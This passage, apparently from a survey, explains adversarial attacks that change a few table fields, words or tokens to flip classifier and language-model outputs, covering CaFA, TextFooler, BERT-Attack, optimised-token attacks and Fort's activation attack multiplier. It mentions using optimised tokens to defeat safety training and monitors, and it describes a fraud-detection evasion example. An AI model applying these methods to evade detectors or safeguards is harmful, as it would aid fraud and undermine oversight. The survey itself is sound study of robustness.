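where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss, δᵢ is the change to the field and Rᵢ is the size of its range. For a category, it adds the scores of all the one-hot coordinates. It then freezes the field with the lowest score at its original value and runs TabPGD again on the rest, repeating this until the attack stops improving or reaches 30 rounds. If TabPGD changed income, age and employment type with scores of 0.6, 0.02 and 0.3, CWL0 would freeze age first. A frozen field stays frozen even if it would have been useful in a later combination, so the final count is an upper bound on the minimum.

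In the last stage, CaFA makes the row obey relations between fields that it mined earlier from the training data. These relations are denial constraints, which state that certain conditions cannot all hold for the same pair of records. For example, a constraint might forbid one web address from being no longer than another while containing more digits. If a reference record describes an address with 30 characters, 25 of them digits, then a new row with 30 or fewer characters can have at most 25 digits.

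If a row breaks any of these rules, CaFA frees some of the row's fields and uses a logic solver to find permitted values for them. It starts with the fields it estimates to be least constrained, frees at most half of all fields, and searches for the smallest number of freed fields that works. The solver does not check the classifier's output, so a repair can undo the attack.

### Success with and without the mined rules

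Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on three datasets, using 1,000 records in each of three runs. The phishing dataset has 10 fields, the bank marketing dataset has 11, and their version of Adult has 13. The following results are for a neural network with five hidden layers.

| Dataset | Stages used | Misclassified | Misclassified and valid | Average fields changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Without mined rules | 94.0% | 47.4% | 2.1 |
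| Phishing | With mined rules | 63.5% | 58.5% | 3.1 |
| Bank | Without mined rules | 78.1% | 16.0% | 2.9 |
| Bank | With mined rules | 44.7% | 27.3% | 4.1 |
| Adult | Without mined rules | 87.5% | 20.4% | 2.3 |
| Adult | With mined rules | 65.2% | 32.4% | 3.2 |

A row is valid here if it obeys the mined rules, and the last column covers only attacks that were both valid and successful. Enforcing the rules added about one changed field on average, as we would expect when one change forces another. It also caused many attacks to fail, but more of the remaining attacks were valid. The averages with and without the rules cover different sets of records, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of how many extra fields the rules require per record.

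Changing fewer fields produced more valid rows even before the solver repaired any. On phishing data, TabPGD alone changed 5.5 fields on average, and 19% of its rows satisfied the rules. Adding CWL0 reduced the average to 2.1 fields and raised the share of valid rows to 50%. The original row usually satisfied the rules, so an attack that changed less of it had fewer chances to break them. Ordinary PGD made the model misclassify every record, but only 0.3% of its rows were valid.

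An attack that changes fewer fields can make larger changes to each one. On phishing data with the mined rules, MoEvA2, a genetic-algorithm attack, needed to change 2.0 fields, versus 3.1 for CaFA. But its largest numerical change averaged 20% of the field's range, versus 2% for CaFA, and its success rate was lower, at 43.5%.

The second architecture tested was TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. With the rules enforced, CaFA succeeded on 44.1% of the phishing records, 17.6% of the bank records and 43.7% of the Adult records, changing 3.7 to 4.6 fields on average. TabNet was harder to fool than the ordinary network on two datasets and easier on the third.

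All these success rates depend on the rules that decide which rows are valid. The 5,000 rules chosen for the bank data rejected 75% of the rows in which Ben-Tov and colleagues had deliberately broken a known relation, but also 12% of genuine records. A set of 3.5 million rules rejected all the broken rows, but also 86% of genuine records.

CaFA succeeds far more often under a more permissive set of constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier mined simpler rules and concluded that constraints make attacks much less successful, but those rules caught only 8% of the broken rows in the bank data. When Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same method to mine rules for CaFA, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of bank records, compared with 27.3% under the stricter set. They found similarly high rates on the other two datasets, which suggests that the earlier attacks failed partly because they searched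 poorly.

The true rates could be higher or lower, because the mined rules may accept some impossible rows and reject some real ones. The formula for success also divides by all test records, including those already misclassified, which made up 5% to 14% for the ordinary network.

Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore also tried to apply the changes to 11 real phishing pages. Up to six of them (about 55%) evaded the detector. One attack changed three fields: the length of the web address rose from 112 to 113 characters, the number of digits fell from 15 to 14, and one yes/no field switched. In this test, the mined rules did no better than simply minimising the number of changes, because they missed some of the finer relations between fields. However, 11 pages are too few to give a reliable success rate.

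### A large loss of accuracy but no flip count

Some of the most damaging attacks on tabular models do not show how many fields an attacker must change. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested five neural architectures, including TabNet and TabTransformer, on phishing URLs, credit applications, botnet traffic and intensive-care patient records. It attacked only the most important class in each dataset, such as rejected loans, and counted any invalid row as a failed attack.

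Their method starts with CAPGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its step size as it goes and repairs simple relations after each step. On phishing addresses, CAPGD reduced TabTransformer's accuracy from 93.6% to 10.9%, while an earlier constrained version of PGD reduced it only to 91.9%. On credit data, it reduced the accuracy of another architecture, RLN, from 68.3% to 0.2%.

CAPGD, a gradient attack, had no effect on any of the five models for botnet traffic, where rows must satisfy 360 linear constraints. A defender who tested only with gradients would have thought these models were perfectly robust. The full Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which combines CAPGD with the genetic search from MoEvA2, lowered accuracy by up to 96.1 percentage points more than CAPGD alone. That maximum almost certainly comes from the botnet data, where the models had kept accuracies of 95% to 98% under CAPGD.

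Simonetto and colleagues limited the L2 distance to 0.5 in all these tests, so the results do not show how many fields must change to flip a prediction. The phishing data have 63 fields, and moving one field by 0.5 produces the same L2 distance as moving all 63 by 0.063. If categories are one-hot encoded without scaling, switching a single category exceeds the limit. The attack could therefore have reduced accuracy to almost nothing without using the sparse changes that some attackers would find easiest.

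### Decision trees and newer models

Most of these attacks need gradients, so we learn little from them about decision trees, which are still widely used for tables. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* tested CatBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, on network-traffic records with two numerical and two categorical fields. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, did not change a single prediction, probably because small changes rarely move a record across a threshold in a tree.

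A2PM flipped more of this model's predictions than any other attack, and it probably changed two or three of the four fields in a typical case. The study measures distance as the number of changed one-hot coordinates plus the scaled size of the numerical changes, so switching one category adds 2. A2PM's median distance was 2.05, which probably means that it typically switched one category and slightly changed one or both numbers. HopSkipJump, restricted to valid codes, succeeded less often, and its median distance of 4.0 is consistent with switching both categories.

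A separate test measured how often A2PM could make the model label network attacks as harmless. It succeeded for 84.5% of the 737 records that the model had not already labeled harmless, again at a median distance of about 2. A single category switch may therefore be very effective against trees, although the test did not check relations between fields. Exact search could find the true minimum for this kind of model.

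None of these studies tests tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables and can then classify rows of a new table without further training. These models' predictions depend partly on the labelled rows supplied with each query, so the number of changed fields needed to flip an ordinary network's or tree's prediction may not apply to them.

### When one change is worse than three

Kireev and colleagues object to counting changed fields because an attacker cares about money, and some fields cost more to change than others. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, Kireev's approach requires someone to assign a financial cost to changing each field, and the attack must stay within a budget. Kireev and colleagues also consider what the attacker gains.

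If cᵢ is the price of changing field i, the cost budget can be written as

sum of cᵢ over the changed fields ≤ B

A flip budget is the special case in which every price is 1. A condition on gain can be written as

G − sum of cᵢ over the changed fields ≥ τ

where G is what the attacker receives if the attack works and τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble.

A fraudster trying to get a purchase past a bank's detector could use an account in another country, which changes one field but costs 1,200 euros to arrange. The fraudster could instead change three fields for 35 euros in total (5 for the email address, 20 for the delivery option and 10 for the time of the order).

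| Attack | Changed fields | Cost | Profit on a purchase worth 1,000 | Profit on a purchase worth 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a foreign account | 1 | 1,200 | −200 | 3,800 |
| Change email, delivery and time | 3 | 35 | 965 | 4,965 |

A test with a budget of one flip would find only the foreign account, which loses money on the smaller purchase, and would miss the three changes that the fraudster would make. A cost budget of 100 euros finds those changes and excludes the account. But if the bank blocked the cheaper attack, the foreign account would still be profitable for the larger purchase, and a fixed budget of 100 euros would miss it. A budget based on gain avoids this problem by letting the attacker spend more when there is more to win.

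The effort or money needed to change a field is often unknown and varies between attackers. For example, someone who already has a foreign account needs nothing extra to use it. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid setting these values by hand and instead limit the number of changed fields and the size of each numerical change. These limits work on any table, but they only roughly reflect how hard the changes are to make. In their phishing test, a small change to a web address took little effort, while a larger one could have required buying a new domain, although both would count as changing the same field.

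## How few changed words flip a text classifier?

A text offers an attacker far more possible flips than a table does. If a text has 20 positions and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each position has 49,999 possible replacements. The number of ways to change a single token is

20 × 49,999 = 999,980

or about one million. There are 190 ways to choose two positions, so the number of ways to change two tokens is

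190 × 49,999² ≈ 4.75 × 10¹¹

Most of these changes produce nonsense. A word-substitution attack therefore draws on a list of permitted replacements for each position. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, write S(x, i) for the words allowed at position i, including the original word. With a limit of k changed positions, the attacker may use any text x′ that satisfies

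x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i, and ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ k

If each of the 20 words has eight permitted replacements, there are 160 single changes and 12,160 pairs of changes, and an attacker could try them all. If the attacker can change any number of words, there are 9²⁰ versions of the text, or about 10¹⁹. Jia and colleagues set no limit on the number of changed words, and calculate that the median film review in IMDB, a common test set, has 10³¹ permitted versions.

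### A standard attack, step by step

TextFooler is the attack that later studies most often use for comparison. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who sees the classifier's confidence scores but not its parameters. It first ranks the words by deleting each in turn and recording how far the score for the correct class falls:

importance of word i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

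F is the score for the correct class. If deleting a word changes the predicted class, the attack also adds the rise in the new class's score. It ignores common function words such as "the".

Suppose a classifier gives "a dull film with a predictable plot" a score of 0.90 for "negative" and switches to "positive" below 0.50.

| Word deleted | Score for "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.65 | 0.25 |
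| predictable | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| plot | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "dull" and collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to keep words with opposite meanings apart. It keeps those that are the same part of speech as "dull" and leave the whole sentence similar enough to the original. Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

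If "slow" lowers the score to 0.68 and "tedious" raises it to 0.92, the attack keeps "slow" and moves on to "predictable". Suppose replacing that word with "foreseeable" gives 0.44 and replacing it with "unsurprising" gives 0.47. Both change the prediction, so the attack chooses the one that leaves the sentence more similar to the original. It has used two flips in total.

The ranking is only a guide, because deleting a word and replacing it with a synonym can have different effects. The attack also never restores a word that no longer needs to be changed, so it may use more flips than necessary. Still, the attack is much weaker without the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, accuracy after the attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on short film reviews and from 12.5% to 80.8% on news.

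### Results from 2018 to 2020

An earlier paper, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), used a genetic algorithm to change at most 20% of the words in a film review. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews that a recurrent network had classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. The experiment cut reviews to 100 words, so the average was at most about 15 words.

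Alzantot and colleagues also attacked a model trained on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attack changed only the second sentence, which has nine words on average. It succeeded 70% of the time and changed 23% of those words, or about two.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of the language model BERT to attack another copy trained as a classifier. The first copy generates replacement words that fit the context at each position. The original word stays in the input, because without it a model filling the gap in "I like the ___" might produce "dog" as readily as "cat". The following results compare this attack with TextFooler on BERT classifiers.

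| Texts | Average length | Accuracy before | Left by TextFooler | Words changed by TextFooler | Left by BERT-Attack | Words changed by BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, second sentence | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% (1.5) | 7.4% | 12.4% (1) |
| News summaries | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% (9) | 10.6% | 15.4% (7) |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% (20) | 5.1% | 4.1% (6) |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% (13) | 11.4% | 4.4% (9) |
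| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% (104) | 15.5% | 1.1% (10) |

The numbers in brackets are the average share of changed words multiplied by the average length, so they are only rough counts. BERT-Attack changed a much smaller share of the words in a news article than in an SNLI sentence, but the smaller share came to about ten words instead of one. Li and colleagues suggest that long reviews are easy to attack because the classifier's output depends on only a few of the words.

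Older networks were easier to fool than BERT. In Jin and colleagues' tests on IMDB, TextFooler reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words, or about eight. It had to change 5.1% of the words to reduce a recurrent network's accuracy to 0.3%. TextFooler could easily make a classifier label a real news article as fake, but making it label a fake article as real was much harder.

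Sometimes one word is enough. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replaced "experienced" with "skilled" in a complaint that a business should hire experienced sales staff, and BERT's prediction changed from the most negative of five ratings to the most positive. The white-box attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% by replacing fewer than 5% of the words.

### Did the changes preserve the meaning?

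If a substitution reverses the meaning of a review, the classifier should change its answer, so the attack has not exposed an error. To test for this in an early attack, Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. In a similar test of another early attack by Jin and colleagues, people gave the original and altered text the same label for 92% of the film-review sentences and 85% of the SNLI pairs.

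Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, thought such checks were too lenient. Earlier studies had often asked people how similar two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if the changed word alters the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum.

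TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's only 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. People shown a mix of real and altered film-review sentences correctly identified 69.2% of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some adversarial examples clearly change the meaning of the text. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, but many human readers would also judge the edited review to be negative.

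Some evidence also suggests that most changes to longer texts exploit weaknesses specific to the attacked model. Jin and colleagues tested altered texts that fooled one classifier on two others. On IMDB, the other classifiers still gave the original answer for 75% to 90% of the texts. If the substitutions had usually reversed the sentiment, we would expect all three models to change their answers. On SNLI, the other models gave the original answer only 49% to 68% of the time. Either the models share more weaknesses on SNLI, or the changes altered the correct answer more often.

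The second explanation is plausible because the answer to an SNLI question can depend on small differences. For example, "a kid with a red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", although "kid" and "girl" are close in meaning.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's purpose. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share illegally copied PDFs. Their readers know that someone has altered the document and don't mind if it looks odd, as long as they can understand it.

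### What happens when the limits are tightened

Morris and colleagues then changed TextFooler's rules to match human judgement, using surveys to find thresholds at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning was intact. The new version, TFAdjusted, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the old and new sentences. (Jin and colleagues give the original threshold for words as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.) TFAdjusted also rejects any change that adds a grammatical error, but it uses the same search procedure as TextFooler. Both versions attacked BERT classifiers.

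| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

MultiNLI contains sentence pairs like those in SNLI but is more varied. Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, which suggests that most of the original attacks depended on loose rules about synonyms. Removing the threshold for individual words had the largest effect, with TFAdjusted then succeeding 53% to 87% of the time. Removing only the grammar check raised success by less than two points.

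A weak search does not seem to explain the fall. Under the same strict rules, the genetic search used more than 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's greedy search, but succeeded on only 12.0% of the film-review sentences, compared with 10.6% for the greedy search. Neither search is exhaustive, so the true rate could still be higher.

Some of the lost attacks may have been valid, because a numerical threshold strict enough to exclude most bad synonyms will also exclude some good ones. A real attacker could also choose replacements by hand. So although the original success rates were too high, the strict rates may be too low.

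Tighter rules also make the average flip count misleading. On the film-review sentences, the average share of changed words fell from 18.9% to 11.1%, or from about four words to two. Tighter rules can't reduce the minimum number of changes a given sentence needs, so the average probably fell because the attack now succeeded only on sentences that needed few changes.

At least one of the surviving attacks changed a single word. Replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive, although almost all readers would still call the review negative.

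### Changing letters instead of words

An attacker can misspell words instead of searching for synonyms. A reader can often correct the mistake easily, but the classifier may no longer recognise the word. Roth and colleagues describe attacks that use neighbouring keys on the keyboard, common misspellings such as "acheive", and look-alike characters such as "cl" for "d".

Changing one character counts as one flip for a model that reads characters, but it can count as several for a model that reads tokens. For example, a model may store "dull" as a single token but split an unfamiliar spelling of it into three. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), a study of machine-text detectors, tested replacing letters with look-alikes and adding zero-width spaces. Both edits changed many of the tokens read by the language model Falcon, even though the text looked similar.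 A limit of a few characters may therefore permit many token flips.

Misspellings often add or drop a letter, and some attacks insert or delete whole words. Hamming distance is a poor measure of such changes, for example when an attacker turns "the film was dull" into "the old film was dull".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the | film | was | dull | (empty) |
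| Changed | the | old | film | was | dull |

Four of the five positions differ, although the attacker inserted only one word. Strictly, Hamming distance is defined only for texts of equal length.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. Here it is 1. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i symbols of one text and the first j of the other, a program can calculate it step by step:

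D(i, j) = min { D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c }

The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a replacement. The term c is 0 if the two symbols match and 1 if they don't. The calculation starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because emptying a text takes one deletion per symbol and building one from nothing takes one insertion per symbol.

The number of edits depends on whether you count words or characters. Inserting "old" and a space is one word edit but four character edits. Edit distance can also count a single slip as two edits, such as swapping two letters to turn "achieve" into "acheive".

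Allowing insertions and deletions also gives the attacker more choices. A 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 single replacements, as in the earlier HotFlip example. The attacker could also make 200 deletions and 14,070 insertions, though some of these edits produce identical texts.

HotFlip needed to change about eight characters in a text of that length, and in one case a single letter was enough, but it had white-box access to a model that read characters. Jin and colleagues compare how TextFooler and a black-box attack that relies mainly on misspellings perform against a recurrent network that classified IMDB reviews. The misspelling attack succeeded 86.7% of the time and changed 6.9% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1%. For a review of average length, that is about 15 words compared with 11, although the misspelling attack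 may have needed to change only one letter in each word.

### Classifiers built from large language models

Recent attacks on smaller models still often succeed by replacing a single word. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most successful attacks replaced only one. Attacks that needed one to three replacements were most common against a recurrent network, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT. The order was reversed for attacks that needed four or more. Stronger models seem to require more changes to fool, but these figures leave out texts where every attack failed.

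Engineers commonly turn a large language model into a classifier in one of two ways. They replace its final layer with one that outputs a class and train the model on labelled examples, or they prompt the model with an instruction and the text, then convert its written answer into a class. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) calls the second kind a zero-shot classifier because it needs no training for the task. A word-substitution attack works the same way on both, since the attacker changes words in the text to be classified.

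Such attackers often see only the predicted class. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for a small set of words that is enough to preserve the prediction. It tests a set by keeping those words, hiding others at random, and measuring how often the prediction stays the same. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping both "great" and "character" was enough, while keeping "great" alone was not. The attack then replaces words from that set. Because it tests words together, it can find combinations that TextFooler's word-by-word ranking would miss.

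Liang and colleagues allowed at most 100 queries per text and found that zero-shot models were highly vulnerable, while models trained for the task were more robust. They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 both zero-shot and trained, so training appears to help even when model size stays the same.

The attack in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces words at random until the class changes, then tries to restore original words and find better synonyms while keeping the text misclassified. It records which positions most often change the class and favours those in later attempts. It did better than earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

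Larger models do not reliably need more flips. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) gives twelve results for each combination of model and attack. TextFooler left BERT with an average accuracy of 12.2% and the much larger Llama 2 with 15.6%. DeepWordBug, which edits characters, left BERT with 11.4% and Llama 2 with 16.1%. Llama 2 did only slightly better, and accuracy alone does not measure how much text the attacks had to change.

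In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers of many sizes, which they trained from the Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and the Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion). Their main attack uses gradients to choose ten tokens and adds them to the end of a text. Every original word stays in place, so the edit distance is ten tokens.

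On IMDB, this attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Model size made no clear difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and on a test of harmful answers, but not on spam.

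Howe and colleagues fixed the length of this attack at ten tokens, so these results show how often ten tokens are enough, not how many are needed to flip each model's prediction. The added tokens could be meaningless, whereas a substitution attack has to find acceptable synonyms. Howe and colleagues mention one earlier study, by Yang and colleagues, which used substitutions and found that larger models were somewhat more robust.

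## What can a few changed tokens do to a large language model?

A language model generates text by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability, adding one token to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text. A text classifier has only a few possible answers, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000ᵗ possible continuations of t tokens.

An attacker can therefore aim for very different results. One attacker might want a different answer to a multiple-choice question, and another might want the model to write a particular paragraph word for word. If the model always picks the likeliest token, the changed prompt x′ produces the exact continuation T₁, T₂, …, T_t when

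T_j = the likeliest token after x′, T₁, …, T_{j−1}, for every j from 1 to t

A single wrong token makes this attack fail. But the attacker usually has more freedom than when attacking a classifier, because they can often add tokens instead of replacing them, and the prompt doesn't have to read naturally.

Accidental edits and deliberate attacks also need different measurements. Suppose a prompt has 1,800 possible small edits, 18 of which change the answer. A typing mistake that makes one of these edits at random has a 1% chance of changing the answer, but an attacker who can try them all will find one that does. Studies of typos and formatting mostly estimate the chance that a random edit changes the answer, while an attack that chooses tokens by optimisation searches for one of the 18.

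### How much answers vary without any edit

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the effect of an edit has to be compared with how much the answers vary without it. Much of this variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, but tiny numerical differences in the hardware's calculations can still change the output.

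*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature 0. In each task, the model had to write a correct call to a software function. The result switched between pass and fail on one task (0.7%) for Llama 3.1 8B, three (2.0%) for Llama 3.3 70B and four (2.7%) for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Chen and colleagues also tried four trivial variants of each request, such as removing extra spaces or adding a label around the text. Average accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between variants, but changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The spreads they report imply that 0.3% to 4.4% of the calls passed with one wording and failed with another. For Gemini the range was 2.7% to 4.4%, so switching between two wordings changed at least as many results as repeating the same request ten times did.

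The baseline is much higher if any difference in the text counts as a change. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), identical prompts at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Edited prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text, with or without edits to the prompt.

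*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies models that repeatedly build on their own output. At temperature 0.8, two runs from the same prompt ended up in different groups of similar texts about 35% of the time. The paper recommends subtracting a baseline like this one, measured at the same temperature, when estimating the effect of an edit. If 45% of runs switched groups after an edit, the edit would account for only about ten percentage points.

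### Typos, paraphrases and formatting

Small edits to a question can change a noticeable share of a model's answers, even when the edits should make no difference. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. They tested two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output). The 8-billion-parameter model changed 14.9% of its answers, and the 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4%.

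Yang and colleagues then paraphrased one sentence per question instead of swapping gender, which changed about the same share of tokens. The paraphrases changed 14.1% and 6.0% of the answers, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was sensitivity to rewording in general. The remaining difference was statistically significant only for the larger model.

Changing more tokens changed more answers, but not in proportion. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B classified 100 patient descriptions by whether the patient could manage at home. Paraphrasing that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the classifications, and paraphrasing that changed 60% altered 14%.

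For the patient descriptions, Yang and colleagues also sampled ten answers to every unchanged prompt at temperature 0.7 to measure ordinary variation. The effect of the edit exceeded this variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, it was not significantly greater than the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase comparison matters less for robustness than for studying bias, where the question is whether gender in particular affects the answer, because a harmless paraphrase that changes the answer is itself a successful attack.

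Changing one token in a prompt is sometimes enough to make a language model write vulnerable code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested three code-writing models, CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B. The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and programming language. For every token, they tried 18 edits: six that changed one character, six that changed three, and six that replaced the whole token with a similar one. They then tested whether the resulting code worked and was secure.

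In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder leave out a check that kept extracted files inside the intended folder. Such changes are generally unlikely to be ordinary variation between runs, because only 2 of 324 model-task combinations gave inconsistent results across three identical runs at temperature 0. Sternfeld and colleagues also compared ten outputs per prompt at temperature 0.8 and found a similar number of affected tasks.

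At most positions where edits mattered, only a few of the 18 edits tried had any effect. Trying 18 edits at every position produces about 1,800 to 2,600 versions of a typical prompt, so the test is similar to an attacker's search for a single successful flip. Finding a harmful edit this way doesn't mean that a typical typo is dangerous.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how more ordinary kinds of noise affect models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Word-level edits include typos, extra spaces and deleted function words, while padding adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

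| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models were much more robust to padding than Llama 3.1 8B, but not clearly more robust to misspelled or damaged words. Asking Claude to reason step by step helped only a little, reducing the average loss caused by three kinds of word-level edit from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B mostly kept falling as the number of typos rose.

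These losses can be smaller than the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change. If an edit spoils 9% of the answers and corrects another 2%, accuracy falls by seven points although 11% of the answers have changed. Picking the most harmful edit from several noisy results, however, exaggerates the loss. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they can't separate the effect of the edits from ordinary variation between runs.

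Formatting once had much larger effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that prompt formatting could shift a model's score by up to 76 points on some tasks.

Some small edits should change a model's answer, so a model that never changes its answer isn't necessarily better. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six frontier models edited versions of 50 LeetCode programming problems. The models often ignored edits that changed the task. With 90% of the prompt missing, they still passed the original tests in 85% of cases. They may have recognised well-known problems and reproduced familiar solutions, in which case their stability shows little about how carefully they read the prompt.

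### Tokens chosen by optimisation

An attacker who optimises tokens can control a model's output far more precisely than one who edits at random. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested whether adding up to ten tokens to a Wikipedia passage could make a chosen token the most likely continuation. The targets were the 75 most likely continuations before the attack. On average, the attack succeeded for 86.9% of them on Llama 7B, Falcon 7B and Falcon 40B. A very unlikely target might require more than ten added tokens.

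Researchers have also used optimised tokens to defeat models' safety training and the systems that monitor them.

### Fort's attack multiplier

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much text an attacker could control by changing token embeddings directly instead of swapping tokens. Each embedding is a vector of d numbers, which Fort calls activations. The attacker can move this vector to any point in d-dimensional space, whereas a token must be one of about 50,000 possibilities.

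The attacker changed the vectors of the first a tokens in a random prompt to force a continuation of t random tokens. Because the vectors are continuous, the attack could follow the gradient of the loss, usually for 300 steps. It succeeded only if every target token became the model's likeliest choice. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which half the attempts succeeded, and found that it grew in proportion to a:

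t_max = κ × a

The constant κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate for each input vector they control. For example, if κ is 24, an attacker who controls two vectors can dictate about 48 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector (d) | Attack multiplier (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 |
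| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 |

Fort argues that the multiplier κ depends on the length of the vectors, not the number of parameters. The table supports this only roughly, because the largest Pythia model has a lower κ than the second largest despite its longer vectors. The multiplier also varies by a factor of three among the three models with 2,048 numbers per vector.

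The law also covers weaker attackers. If the attacker controls only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector, and the same change has to work on n different prompts with different targets, then

t_max = κ × f × a / n

With an estimated multiplier of 128.4 for Pythia-1.4B, changing a quarter of one vector to attack two prompts at once should control about 16 tokens in each (128.4 × 0.25 / 2). The 12 combinations Fort tested on this model fitted the formula well. An estimate without the partial vectors gave a slightly lower multiplier of 119.

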